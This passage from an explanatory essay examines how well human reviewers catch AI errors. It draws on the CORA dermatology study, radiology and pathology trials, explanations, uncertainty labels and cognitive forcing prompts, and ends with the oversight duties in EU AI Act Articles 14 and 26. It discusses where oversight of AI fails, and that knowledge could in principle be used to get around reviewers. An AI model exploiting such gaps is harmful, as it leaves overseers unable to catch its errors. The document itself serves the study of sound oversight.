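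When the physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may also have been quicker to see support for it in the source. The result is still a warning for companies that add links and assume reviewers will use them to find errors, because a real source can accompany a false claim, as the legal research tools showed.

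Explanations of an AI's recommendations do not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Pictures showing what the AI had based its recommendation on did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

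Showing the model's uncertainty looks more promising, and *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* cites earlier work in which doing so led people to trust a system more appropriately. The benefit depends on how uncertainty is measured. A label based on semantic entropy would mark errors the model repeats consistently as safe, so reviewers would probably look least closely at the errors that most need human review.

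Highlighting doubtful claims has a similar weakness, because a reviewer who reads only the highlighted items can't catch errors that weren't highlighted. Even the best probe in Obeso and colleagues' tests missed more than a quarter of the invented items in long answers. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites similar evidence from radiology, where incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without it. Highlights probably help most when the reviewer also has time to read the rest, or when an automatic source check covers it.

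Reviewers can also commit to an answer before they see the model's. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, but they still abandoned the right answer on about a third of the questions where they had been right and CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show whether the order helped. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

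When reviewers answer first, software can record a disagreement before anyone changes their answer. In the dermatology study, either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right in 219 of the 736 decisions. A company could send such cases to a second person along with both answers and the sources. But having reviewers answer first costs about as much as having staff do all the work, so it is practical only for a small number of important decisions.

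A lighter method is to ask the reviewer a question they can't answer without thinking about the content. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) includes prompts for people to reflect on the assumptions in an AI-generated plan. For the refund agent, the prompt could be "Where did the returns period in this plan come from?" The clerk would look for a source and find none. The missing source is hard to notice when the screen shows only a payment and an "approve" button.

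### When a person and a model do better together

Advice can improve reviewers' accuracy as well as cause automation bias. Of the 46 physicians who used CORA, 37 became more accurate and one became less accurate. After seeing CORA's advice, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. This is a strong argument for hospitals to give physicians CORA rather than have them work without it, regardless of how often the physicians caught its errors.

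In some settings the harm is very small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without a model's help. In 32 observations, or 0.6 percent, they were less accurate after seeing the model's output. Only 12 of those, about 0.2 percent of all observations, met the strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error. The figure is low partly because the model was seldom wrong. If it erred in 1 percent of observations, harm in 0.2 percent would mean that one error in five misled a pathologist.

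People find it harder to improve on a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than physicians using conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a later trial, described in *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, and again did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians working with AI also did not necessarily outperform the AI alone.

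The dermatology counts show how this can happen. CORA alone was right in 87.5 percent of decisions, and physicians using CORA were right in 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers but gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, mostly by keeping their own answer. They would have done better on these questions by accepting every answer from CORA. This is no reason to remove physicians from clinics, because exam questions suit language models unusually well and physicians treating real patients don't choose from a list of options.

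In the same counts, either the physician or CORA was right at the start in 94 percent of decisions, so a reviewer who always chose correctly between them would have been far more accurate than either. But when only one of them was right, it was CORA 78 percent of the time. A second reviewer would have to choose correctly in more than 78 percent of those cases to do better than always siding with CORA.

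People and software working together are sometimes more accurate than either alone. In 2018 Google researchers reported this result for pathologists who used an algorithm to look for breast cancer in lymph nodes. Reviewers are likely to help most when they have information the model lacks, such as a clerk's memory of promising a customer 60 days. A second clerk who only rereads the agent's email would not have that information.

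### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a list, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

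Article 26 also requires the companies and public bodies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Awareness alone also seems a weak protection, since wrong advice misled physicians who had already been trained in AI. A company that plants known errors and records how many its reviewers find would have much better evidence of whether its oversight works.

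These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would have to decide for itself how carefully its clerks check the payments.
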